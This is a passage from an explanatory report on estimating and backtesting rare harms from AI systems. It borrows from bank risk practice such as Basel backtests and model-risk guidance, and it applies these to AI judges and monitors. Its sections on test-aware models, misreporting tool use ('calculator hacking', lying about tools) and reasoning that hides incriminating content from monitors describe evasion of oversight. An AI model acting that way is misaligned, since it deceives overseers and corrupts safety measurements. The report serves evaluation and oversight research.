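For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a harm probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a harm probability of $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 has an exponent of −2.67, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of 1.7%. The developer can make this forecast even if no test query produced a harmful answer, as long as they can calculate the small probabilities.

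Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the method with a simpler forecast that fits a normal distribution to all the values of $\psi$.

| Result for the worst query | Extreme value forecast | Normal fit to all values |
|---|---|---|
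| Typical error | a factor of about 50 | a factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

With 1,000 test queries, the typical error of the extreme value forecast fell to a factor of 16 to 29. Overall, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts are accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but too rough to show that a model narrowly meets a numerical limit.

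These figures concern the probability of one specific sentence per task, such as a statement naming a key ingredient. Jones and colleagues chose this stand-in because a single pass through the model gives its probability, whereas measuring all harmful answers requires repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. Methods like importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need.

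The forecasts also assume that the test set is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds, and a line through ten points changes a good deal with the sample. The largest simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries a day. Above all, the forecasts assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, one model generated both sets from a single instruction. Real attackers adapt to the answers they get, and a forecast fitted to past attempts does not cover a new technique.

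### Setting a judge's threshold from human ratings

The methods so far estimate the harm a model does. Conformal tail risk control instead adjusts a safeguard until the estimated harm is within a limit. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold, with a statistical guarantee that does not require a correct model of the data. Chen and colleagues apply these methods to CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles.

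The developer chooses a tail level α, a limit $L$ on the CVaR of human-rated harm, and an accepted chance δ that the procedure fails. The calibration data are $n$ prompts drawn from the population that the system will serve, several candidate answers to each, a judge's harm score for every candidate and a human harm rating for every candidate. The threshold then follows in four steps:

1. Pick a trial threshold $\lambda$ and, for each prompt, keep only the candidates that the judge scores below it.
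2. Record the worst human rating among the candidates kept. If none remain, the system would decline to answer, which counts as zero harm.
3. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and add a safety margin of $z_{1-\delta}$ standard errors, where $z_{0.95}$ is 1.645.
4. Start from the strictest threshold and loosen it. Stop before the CVaR plus its margin exceeds $L$.

Suppose α = 0.1, $L$ = 0.25 and the standard deviation in the CVaR error formula is 0.08. With 6,000 prompts, the margin is 0.017, so the estimated CVaR can be as high as 0.233. With 60 prompts, the margin is 0.17, so the estimated CVaR must be 0.08 or less. A small calibration set therefore leads to a much stricter threshold, which makes the system reject more good answers.

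A poor judge has a similar effect. Human ratings determine whether the limit is met, so if the judge gives harmful answers low harm scores, the procedure lowers the threshold until few of them get through. A lower threshold also means more rejected answers. If a fifth of a model's answers to a prompt pass, the system needs five attempts on average to produce one that does.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, the CVaR of human-rated harm on new prompts is at most $L$. The bound holds for any rule for choosing among the candidates that pass, because step 2 uses the worst of them. But the CVaR is pooled over all prompts, so the bound may not hold for a particular prompt or group of users.

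For the main method, the guarantee is also only asymptotic, which means that it becomes exact as the number of prompts grows. In a small sample that happens to include no severe harm, the margin can be close to zero, as in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues also test two methods that are valid for any sample size. One relies on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the sample's distribution and the true one to

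$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every point simultaneously. With 6,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the gap is 1.75 percentage points, so the method must assume the worst possible rating for the top 1.75% of outcomes. At α = 0.1, that is about a sixth of the tail. At α = 0.01, it is the entire tail, and the bound equals the worst possible rating whatever the data look like. It takes more than 18,000 rated prompts before this bound can be of any use at α = 0.01. The other method, based on Berk-Jones statistics, is tighter at the extremes but still more conservative than the main one.

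Chen and colleagues suggest that a deployed system draw answers one at a time until one passes the threshold. In calibration, however, each prompt has a limited set of candidate answers, and the prompt counts as harmless if none of them passes. A deployed system that keeps drawing will eventually answer some of those prompts, and the calibration data contain no ratings for such answers. To stay within the guarantee, the system has to decline after as many attempts as there were candidates per prompt in calibration.

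### How the thresholds performed

Chen and colleagues tested all three methods on 10,000 prompts that can provoke toxic text. They generated 40 answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and kept up to 32 after filtering for quality and variety. They used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and the rest to test it. The tests covered CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35 and tail levels of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

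All three methods kept the average CVaR on the test prompts below the limit. The main method came closest to the limit and needed the fewest attempts per answer, and its advantage grew as the tail level shrank. The number of attempts also fell as the judge's scores agreed more closely with the reference ratings, with rank correlations ranging from 0.57 to 0.78.

The researchers rated the answers with an existing toxicity classifier, Detoxify, instead of human raters, because rating 32 candidates for each of 6,000 prompts would have required 192,000 ratings. They used a deliberately biased version of Detoxify as the judge. The experiment shows that the statistics work when the reference ratings are correct by definition, but it does not test whether human ratings are consistent enough to calibrate against. The smallest tail covered a tenth of all prompts, while the disasters that motivate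 the method are far rarer.

### When users or prompts change

The guarantee applies only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, answers to ordinary prompts have a harm rating of 0 and answers to provocative prompts have a rating of 0.4. If 5% of the calibration prompts are provocative, their answers make up half of the worst 10%, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, within a limit of 0.25. If the share of provocative prompts rises to 20% after release, their answers make up all of the worst 10%, and the CVaR rises to 0.4 even though the model, judge and threshold haven't changed.

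Reweighting can correct for a shift of known size. In this example, each provocative calibration prompt would get a weight of about 4 and each ordinary one a weight of about 0.84. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the approach to a broad class of average losses, and warns that large weights may require a larger calibration set and that capping them generally introduces bias. Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the calibration data, such as a new wording of harmful requests that the judge fails to recognise.

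Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold after release. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that tightens or loosens it after every answer, depending on how harmful that answer was. After $T$ answers, the CVaR of the harm from those answers exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$, wherever the prompts come from and even if an adversary chooses them.

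The constant is large when the tail is small. At α = 0.1, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 30, so the proven bound on the excess is still 0.3 after 10,000 answers and falls to 0.05 only after several hundred thousand. Actual results may be much better than this worst case. But the method needs a reliable harm rating for every answer, and it tightens the threshold only after harm has happened, so it cannot replace a test before release.

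## Checking tail estimates against what happens after release

An estimate made before release is a forecast that somebody can compare with what happens once people use the system. Banks make this comparison every trading day. A bank uses a risk model to estimate a threshold that the next day's trading loss should have only a 1% chance of exceeding. It then counts the days when losses exceed the threshold, which are called exceptions.

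### The Basel backtest

The Basel Committee's current standard tests the model for a bank's whole trading book as follows:

1. Each day, the bank calculates a one-day VaR at 99% confidence (α = 0.01).
2. It then records two results for the day. The actual result is the trading book's real profit or loss, excluding fees and commissions. The hypothetical result is the profit or loss the bank would have made by keeping the previous evening's positions unchanged.
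3. The bank counts exceptions over the past 12 months, or 250 trading days, separately for actual and hypothetical losses. The larger count is the one that matters.
4. If the bank can't produce a VaR or a result for some day, that day counts as an exception too.
5. The count puts the model in a green, amber or red zone, which sets a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why banks need both hypothetical and actual losses. Hypothetical losses test the calculation itself, because they exclude losses from trading during the day, which the model was not designed to predict. Actual losses show whether the model captures how much the bank's results vary. Under the rule on missing data, a bank does not benefit from losing the records of a day with large losses.

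An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average, and a model with 98% coverage produces twice as many. The table shows how often models of different quality fall in each zone, based on the guidance's figures for 250 independent days.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Accurate model (99%) | 98% coverage | 97% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
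| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 43.9% of models with 98% coverage. A cut-off at ten would almost never reject an accurate model, but it would accept 97% of models with 98% coverage. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee created an amber zone, where the supervisor asks for more information before acting.

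For other sample sizes, amber begins at the smallest count $k$ for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing $k$ or fewer exceptions. The rule for red is the same, but with 99.99% in place of 95%. The false-alarm rate for the amber threshold is above 5% because $k$ itself counts as amber. With 250 days, an accurate model has a 95.9% chance of five or fewer exceptions, so amber begins at five, and the false-alarm rate is the 10.8% chance of five or more.

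### Exceptions on consecutive days

Four exceptions in a year put a model in the green zone even if they all fall in the same week. Such clustering may mean that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile, and the bank could face several large losses before it can rebuild its capital.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, introduced a test for this. It compares the chance of an exception after an ordinary day, $\pi_{01}$, with the chance after another exception, $\pi_{11}$. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of days in state $j$ that follow a day in state $i$, where 1 means an exception and 0 means none, the test statistic is

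$$\mathrm{LR}=2\log\frac{(1-\hat\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\hat\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\hat\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\hat\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-\hat\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\hat\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}.$$

The denominator uses a single exception rate $\hat\pi$ for all days. If exceptions are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. Four exceptions on consecutive days in the middle of the year give a value of 23.5. Four scattered exceptions give 0.1, but so do four on alternate days, because the test compares only neighbouring days. Christoffersen's full test adds a second statistic that checks the total number of exceptions.

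### Why the test uses VaR when capital depends on expected shortfall

A bank's capital requirement depends on expected shortfall (CVaR), but the backtest uses VaR because it is easier to check. Whatever the distribution of losses, they exceed an accurate 99% VaR on about 1% of days, so the supervisor only has to count those days. Testing expected shortfall requires the sizes of those few losses, which vary a great deal.

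The expected shortfall used for capital also reflects a period of past stress and holding periods longer than a day. The Basel guidance notes that major banks change their positions substantially over several days, so no actual result can be fairly compared with it. A VaR test counts exceptions but ignores their size, so a bank whose four exceptions were each 20 times its VaR would still be in the green zone.

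Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that VaR is elicitable but CVaR is not. A measure is *elicitable* if some penalty for wrong forecasts is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the measure's true value. For the mean, squared error is such a penalty. For VaR of cost at α = 0.01, one such penalty is 99 times as large per unit of error when the cost exceeds the forecast as when it falls short.

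Suppose one system's answers always have a loss of 5, while another's have a loss of 0 in 95% of cases and 10 in the rest. At α = 0.1, both systems have a CVaR of 5. If a suitable penalty existed, a forecast of 5 would minimise the average penalty for each system, and therefore also for a service that sends half of its traffic to each. But that service's losses are 10 in 2.5% of cases, 5 in 50% and 0 in the rest, so its CVaR is 6.25 and the penalty would reward the wrong forecast.

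Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, showed that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. For positive costs, one suitable penalty for a forecast VaR $v$ and a forecast CVaR $e$ is

$$S(v,e;C)=\log e+\frac{1}{e}\Big(v+\frac{\max(C-v,0)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The average of the expression in large brackets is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which is lowest when $v$ is the VaR and equals the CVaR there. Setting $v$ to the VaR therefore leaves $\log e+\mathrm{CVaR}/e$, which is lowest when $e$ equals the CVaR. An auditor can use this penalty to decide which of two developers forecast the tail better.

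Some people took Gneiting's result to mean that nobody could backtest expected shortfall. Acerbi and Székely (2014) disagreed in *Back-testing Expected Shortfall*, arguing that elicitability matters for ranking forecasts against each other but isn't needed to test a single forecast. One of their tests, written for costs over $T$ days, uses the statistic

$$Z=1-\frac{1}{T\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t\,\mathbf 1\{C_t>\mathrm{VaR}_t\}}{\mathrm{CVaR}_t}.$$

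The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 on days with an exception and 0 otherwise. If the forecasts are accurate, $Z$ averages zero. It becomes negative when exceptions are too frequent or too large. With 250 days and α = 0.025, six exceptions that each equal the forecast CVaR give $Z$ = 0.04, while six that are each twice as large give $Z$ = −0.92. In Acerbi and Székely's simulations, the 5% cut-off is near −0.7 for a wide range of tail shapes, so the test rejects the model in the second case. Counting exceptions would not reveal the problem, since an accurate model averages 6.25 exceptions at that level.

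### How banks' models performed

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined daily trading results and VaR forecasts from six large US banks between 1998 and early 2000. Most of the banks' forecasts were conservative, so losses exceeded VaR on fewer than the stated 1% of days. These exceptions were often large, and many came close together during the market turmoil of late summer and autumn 1998. A simple statistical model fitted to each bank's past profits and losses performed about as well as the banks' far more detailed models and adapted better to changes in volatility.

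The same pattern returned on a larger scale in the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank Measures for Market Risk Before, During and After the Financial Crisis* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that large banks' VaR forecasts were highly conservative before the crisis, but that exceptions were too frequent and clustered during it. Supervisors had therefore learned little from years of green results about how the models would perform under stress. Developers could learn just as little from an AI system's quiet first few months about what happens once a new way around its safeguards spreads among users.

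### A claimed harm rate of 1 in 100,000

The Basel procedure can also test a developer's claim about rare harm. Suppose a developer claims that a system causes serious harm in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. Before release, the developer writes down the definition of harm, the users the claim covers and the review procedure. After release, reviewers check a random sample of 500,000 conversations. If the true rate equals the claimed limit and cases are independent, the expected number of harmful conversations is five, and the chance of exactly $k$ is very close to $e^{-5}5^k/k!$. Under the Basel boundary rules, the amber zone then starts at 9 cases and the red zone at 15.

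| True harm rate | Green (0 to 8) | Amber (9 to 14) | Red (15 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 93% | 7% | 0.02% |
| Twice as high | 33% | 58% | 8% |
| Three times as high | 4% | 43% | 53% |
| Five times as high | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

A system twice as harmful as claimed stays green a third of the time. The power of the test depends mainly on the expected number of exceptions, so half a million conversations, with 5 expected, do not provide far more evidence than the bank's 250 trading days, with 2.5 expected. With two million conversations, amber would start at 28 cases, and a system twice as harmful as claimed would stay green only about 2% of the time.

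The test is weaker when harmful conversations share a cause. Suppose they come in groups of five because each successful trick spreads to several users. A system that exactly meets the claimed rate then has a 26% chance of landing in amber or red, instead of 7%, and an 8% chance of red. An auditor can look for such groups by date, wording or type of user. If five independent cases fall at random over 250 days, the chance that three or more share a day is about 1 in 6,000. Three on one day would therefore suggest a common cause, even though the total is green.

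Developers can also adapt the distinction between actual and hypothetical losses. The actual count covers what users received, including any fixes made after release. For the hypothetical count, the developer would rerun the same conversations on the version it originally tested, with its original safeguards. For example, a quick patch might hold the actual count to 4 while the rerun produces 11. The patch protected users, but the rerun's amber result casts doubt on the original estimate. Using the larger count prevents the patch from hiding an error in that estimate.

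The rule on missing data needs more adjustment. If reviewers could not read 0.01% of the sample, counting each unread conversation as harmful would add 50 cases and put any system in the red zone. A developer could instead report how many conversations are missing and why, and check whether they differ from the rest. Conversations missing because users deleted them at random are less worrying than those missing because the system crashed while doing something dangerous.

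Banks must also document and explain every exception. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, is a partial equivalent for AI. It came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can explain individual failures, but a backtest also needs the number of conversations reviewed and a limit stated in advance.

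### Harm that the review misses

A bank knows what it lost each day, but reviewers may not recognise a harmful conversation. If they catch only half of the cases, a system twice as harmful as claimed produces five detected cases on average and stays green 93% of the time. False alarms inflate the count, and an automated judge that flags one harmless conversation in 100,000 adds five cases. People can remove these by checking the flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to find. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations without finding any harm to show that missed cases are rarer than 1 in 100,000.

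One easier check is to plant known harmful conversations in the review queue. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, a first correction is to divide the number of real harmful conversations they find by 0.8. This works only if the planted conversations are as hard to recognise as the real ones. Some harm can't be detected from the text. For example, a wrong dose may look reasonable to a reviewer, and the patient may never report what happened.

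A count also covers only the kinds of harm that somebody has defined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited use. Starting with a small group of users limits the damage from such failures, but it produces too few conversations to test a claim about very rare harm.

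### Model updates

Developers may update a system several times a year, and each new version could reset the count. If reviewers spread the 500,000 conversations evenly over a year and the count restarts every month, the expected count is 0.42 cases a month. Amber then begins at two cases, and a system twice as harmful as claimed stays green in about 80% of months.

Banks avoid this problem, even though their portfolios change every day, by comparing each day's loss with that day's VaR. This tests how well the bank forecasts risk, whatever it holds. An AI developer could likewise publish a forecast for every version and add up the expected cases. Suppose reviewers check 300,000 conversations from a first version with a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, and 400,000 from a second with a claimed rate of 1 in 200,000. The expected counts are 3 and 2, so the total is again 5 and the boundaries of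 9 and 15 still apply. The developer should also keep a separate count for each version, because a good version's low count can offset a bad version's high count in the total.

### OpenAI's forecasts compared with production

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed published comparison of this kind. The OpenAI researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader estimated how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations.

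OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate in use | Forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
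| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They isolated this cause by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation, much as a bank holds positions fixed when it calculates a hypothetical result. Without the simulation's inaccuracies, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

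Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful when rates changed, with the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer can't know in advance which behaviours will change this much, but the simulation can give a warning that the old rates can't, as it did for lying about tools.

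Also, not all of the forecasts were made before release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the launch, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the production results. Registering the forecasts first prevented them from fitting the forecasts to the results, but a release decision would have had to rely on the first set.

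These results also show a problem with applying the Basel zones to very large samples. The production data for GPT-5.4 contained about 700,000 conversations. If the grader checked one answer in each, the forecast for sexual content implies about 645 cases, and the measured rate implies about 771. The red zone would begin at about 740, so the forecast would fall in it despite being off by a factor of only 1.2. The zone boundaries don't account for the forecast's own sampling error.

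A developer can avoid this by stating a ceiling with a safety margin instead of a best guess. A ceiling of twice the forecast would have been too low for five of the 20 behaviours. Checking many behaviours also makes a false alarm more likely. If each had the 7% false-alarm rate of the earlier example and they were independent, a developer whose estimates were all accurate would have about a 75% chance of at least one amber or red result.

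The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations. Their production figures come from the second and third weeks after release and exclude business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so they can't confirm claims about those uses.

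Agreement between forecast and production gives no information about harm that the grader misses in both. The method is also of little use for the rarest harms. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For entirely new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000, and only by assuming that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

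External auditors cannot see private conversations, but they can run a weaker version of the test with public data. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

A model may detect a test and behave differently in it, which biases the estimate however many answers it includes. Market prices do not react to a bank's risk calculation in this way. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests. It also classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of those simulated by reusing real ones, so the reuse removed most of the clues in ordinary chat.

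Simulations of agent tasks are harder to pass off as real use, because someone has to imitate what the agent gets back when it opens files and runs programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 runs by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This supports the comparison, but it can't rule out awareness that the models didn't write down.

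Apollo Research tested Astra separately and found expressed awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model expressed awareness so often and testing lasted only three days.

Models can behave better in real use than in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness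 by adding a standard margin to every estimate, because the direction of the bias can vary.

Counting harm after release can reveal the bias without explaining it. If a model causes harm in 1 in 100,000 conversations during tests but 1 in 20,000 in real use, a review of 500,000 real conversations puts it in the red zone 99% of the time. This assumes that reviewers recognise the harm, and some monitors rely on the model's written reasoning to do so. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If harm counts fall after a switch to such a model, the developer should check a sample of the agents' actions and their real consequences before concluding that the new model is safer.

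## Validating the models that do the scoring

People who count harmful answers usually rely on a judge to identify them, as do developers who select, train or test by a tail criterion. Errors in the judge can therefore change every tail figure even when the model being scored stays the same. Suppose a model never causes harm, and the judge scores 99.9% of its answers correctly but gives the remaining one in 1,000 a harm score of 100. At α = 0.01, the judge's errors alone produce a measured CVaR of 10, the same as for the earlier model that did cause harm of 100 once in 1,000 answers.

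Banks face the same problem with the models they use to price assets and estimate losses. They call it model risk, and US supervisors have published guidance on it for 15 years.

### US guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but under SR 26-2 the timing depends on what the model is for, how it works and how often it changes.

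SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but keeps other AI models in scope. A classifier that turns text into a harm score would probably count as a model, while a language model that writes a verdict would not. AI developers aren't banks, so for them the guidance is only a source of good practice.

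The exclusion may not last. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. US agencies have since proposed new guidance on risks from outside suppliers, with comments due by 16 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Regulators Want Three More Years of Market Risk Reporting*.

British and Canadian guidance has a wider scope. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its statement SS1/23 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that produces written verdicts could qualify. Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

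### The London Whale

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new VaR model for its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office's traders in London, one of whom the press later called "the London Whale", had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies default on their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the office had pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. The new model halved the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trading.

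JPMorgan's task force described in its January 2013 report on the losses how validation had failed. The analyst who built the model had never built a VaR model before. The bank's Model Review Group concentrated on the method and on test results that the office supplied, and it required little backtesting. It also did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's, because it assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate.

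Staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, that formula gives 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not tell how much of the fall in VaR it explained.

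In May 2012 the bank withdrew the model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year, and regulators fined the bank more than $1 billion. The model's lower figure removed a warning while the traders were enlarging the position, though the model did not create it.

The bank could have caught the problem by running both models on the same portfolio and explaining the difference. AI developers also change judges. Suppose a company will release a model only if its CVaR of harm is at most 5. The model scores 8 with the current judge, and the team switches to a newer judge that scores it 4. The newer judge may well be better, but reviewers outside the team should check by scoring the same answers with both judges and having people rate the answers on which the judges differ most.

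### Applying the guidance to a judge

Under SR 26-2, validation begins with *conceptual soundness*, a review of a model's design, assumptions and data. For a judge, reviewers would ask what the score means and whether the model could have learned that from its training data. For example, a cost model trained only on comparisons within each prompt was not trained for use in a pooled CVaR. The agencies warn that even a sound model carries high risk if misused. Where theory offers little help, they suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models, both of which seem more practical for a neural network than proving that its design is right.

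*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what happened. For a judge, the closest equivalent is to compare its scores with people's assessments of how harmful the same answers are. Ideally, those people have the relevant expertise, since a panel without a pharmacist could approve a fatal dose that the judge also approved. The comparison should include answers from the current policy, because training against a judge can make the judge's errors more common.

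To monitor the judge, a developer needs two samples, because one alone can't separate changes in the judge from changes in what it scores. The first is a fixed set of human-rated answers, which the judge rescores every week. If those scores move, the judge has changed. The second is a fresh sample of current answers, which people rate. If the judge agrees less with people on the fresh sample but its scores on the fixed set stay the same, users or the policy have shifted toward cases the judge scores less accurately.

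The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also recommend *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the traders but still accepted the traders' tests. A second language model that checks the first judge's verdicts can be useful, but it has no authority to delay a release, so a person has to be responsible for acting on the problems it finds.

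Many judges come from another company. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare answers on HarmBench. A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data, but the agencies still expect the bank to learn about the model's design and performance and to keep checking its results. If a bank customises the product, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to SR 26-2, recommends documenting, justifying and evaluating the changes. A grading prompt is a customisation in this sense. Rewording "Is this answer harmful?" as "Would this answer cause serious harm?" can change a tail figure even though the vendor's model is the same, so an auditor needs the exact prompt and model version behind each result.

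Finally, the agencies advise banks to assess risk in aggregate, because several models can depend on the same data or assumptions. If three judges each miss 10% of severely harmful answers, and their misses are independent, all three will miss about one such answer in 1,000. If they learned from the same labels and miss the same answers, all three could miss 100 in 1,000. A developer can test for this by giving two judges a set of answers that people have rated severe. If their misses are independent, both judges should miss about 1% of the set. If they both miss the same 8%, the second judge adds little protection. The extreme case is a company that uses one judge to select answers, train the policy, test it and monitor it, because a single error then affects all four steps and the results still agree with each other.

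### Comparing a judge with human raters

Basel's rules include a numerical test of whether a simplified model matches a more detailed one. A bank's risk model leaves out some of the prices and rates that affect a trading desk's positions, and it values the positions more crudely than the desk's own systems do. The Basel Committee's *profit-and-loss attribution test* measures how much these simplifications matter:

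1. Each day, the bank uses the desk's systems to calculate the same hypothetical result, on unchanged positions, that it uses in backtesting.
2. It calculates the profit or loss on the same positions with the risk model's pricing.
3. From the latest 250 days, it computes the Spearman rank correlation between the two series, which is high if they agree on which days were better and which were worse.
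4. It also computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x\,\big|F_{\text{risk model}}(x)-F_{\text{desk}}(x)\big|.$$

A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the distance is below 0.09. It is red if the correlation is below 0.70 or the distance is above 0.12, and amber otherwise. A red desk must calculate its capital using the regulators' standard formula. To use its own model again, it has to return to green and have stayed within the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months.

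Applied to a judge, the test would compare the judge's score for each answer with the average human harm rating on the same scale, just as it compares the risk model's result with the desk's result for each day. The rank correlation of 0.65 between rewording spread and human disagreement in DARC would fall in the red zone. The deliberately biased judges in Chen and colleagues' toxicity experiment, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.78, would fall in the red or amber zone.

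Two of Basel's detailed rules are worth copying. Banks test each desk separately, and a developer should test a judge separately for each kind of harm and each language, because good results on hate speech could otherwise hide poor ones on medical advice. Banks may also align the risk model's input data with the desk's, if they document and justify it, but not the reverse. Similarly, a developer could give the judge the background information that raters had, but showing raters the judge's score before they rate would make their agreement with it meaningless.

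The test would need a further check before anyone used it for tails. Suppose people rate 250 answers for harm. They give 245 of them ratings spread evenly between 0 and 2, and they give the other five a 10. The true CVaR at α = 0.02 is therefore 10. The table shows the results for four faulty judges.

| Judge's error | Rank correlation | Distance | Zone | CVaR from the judge, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
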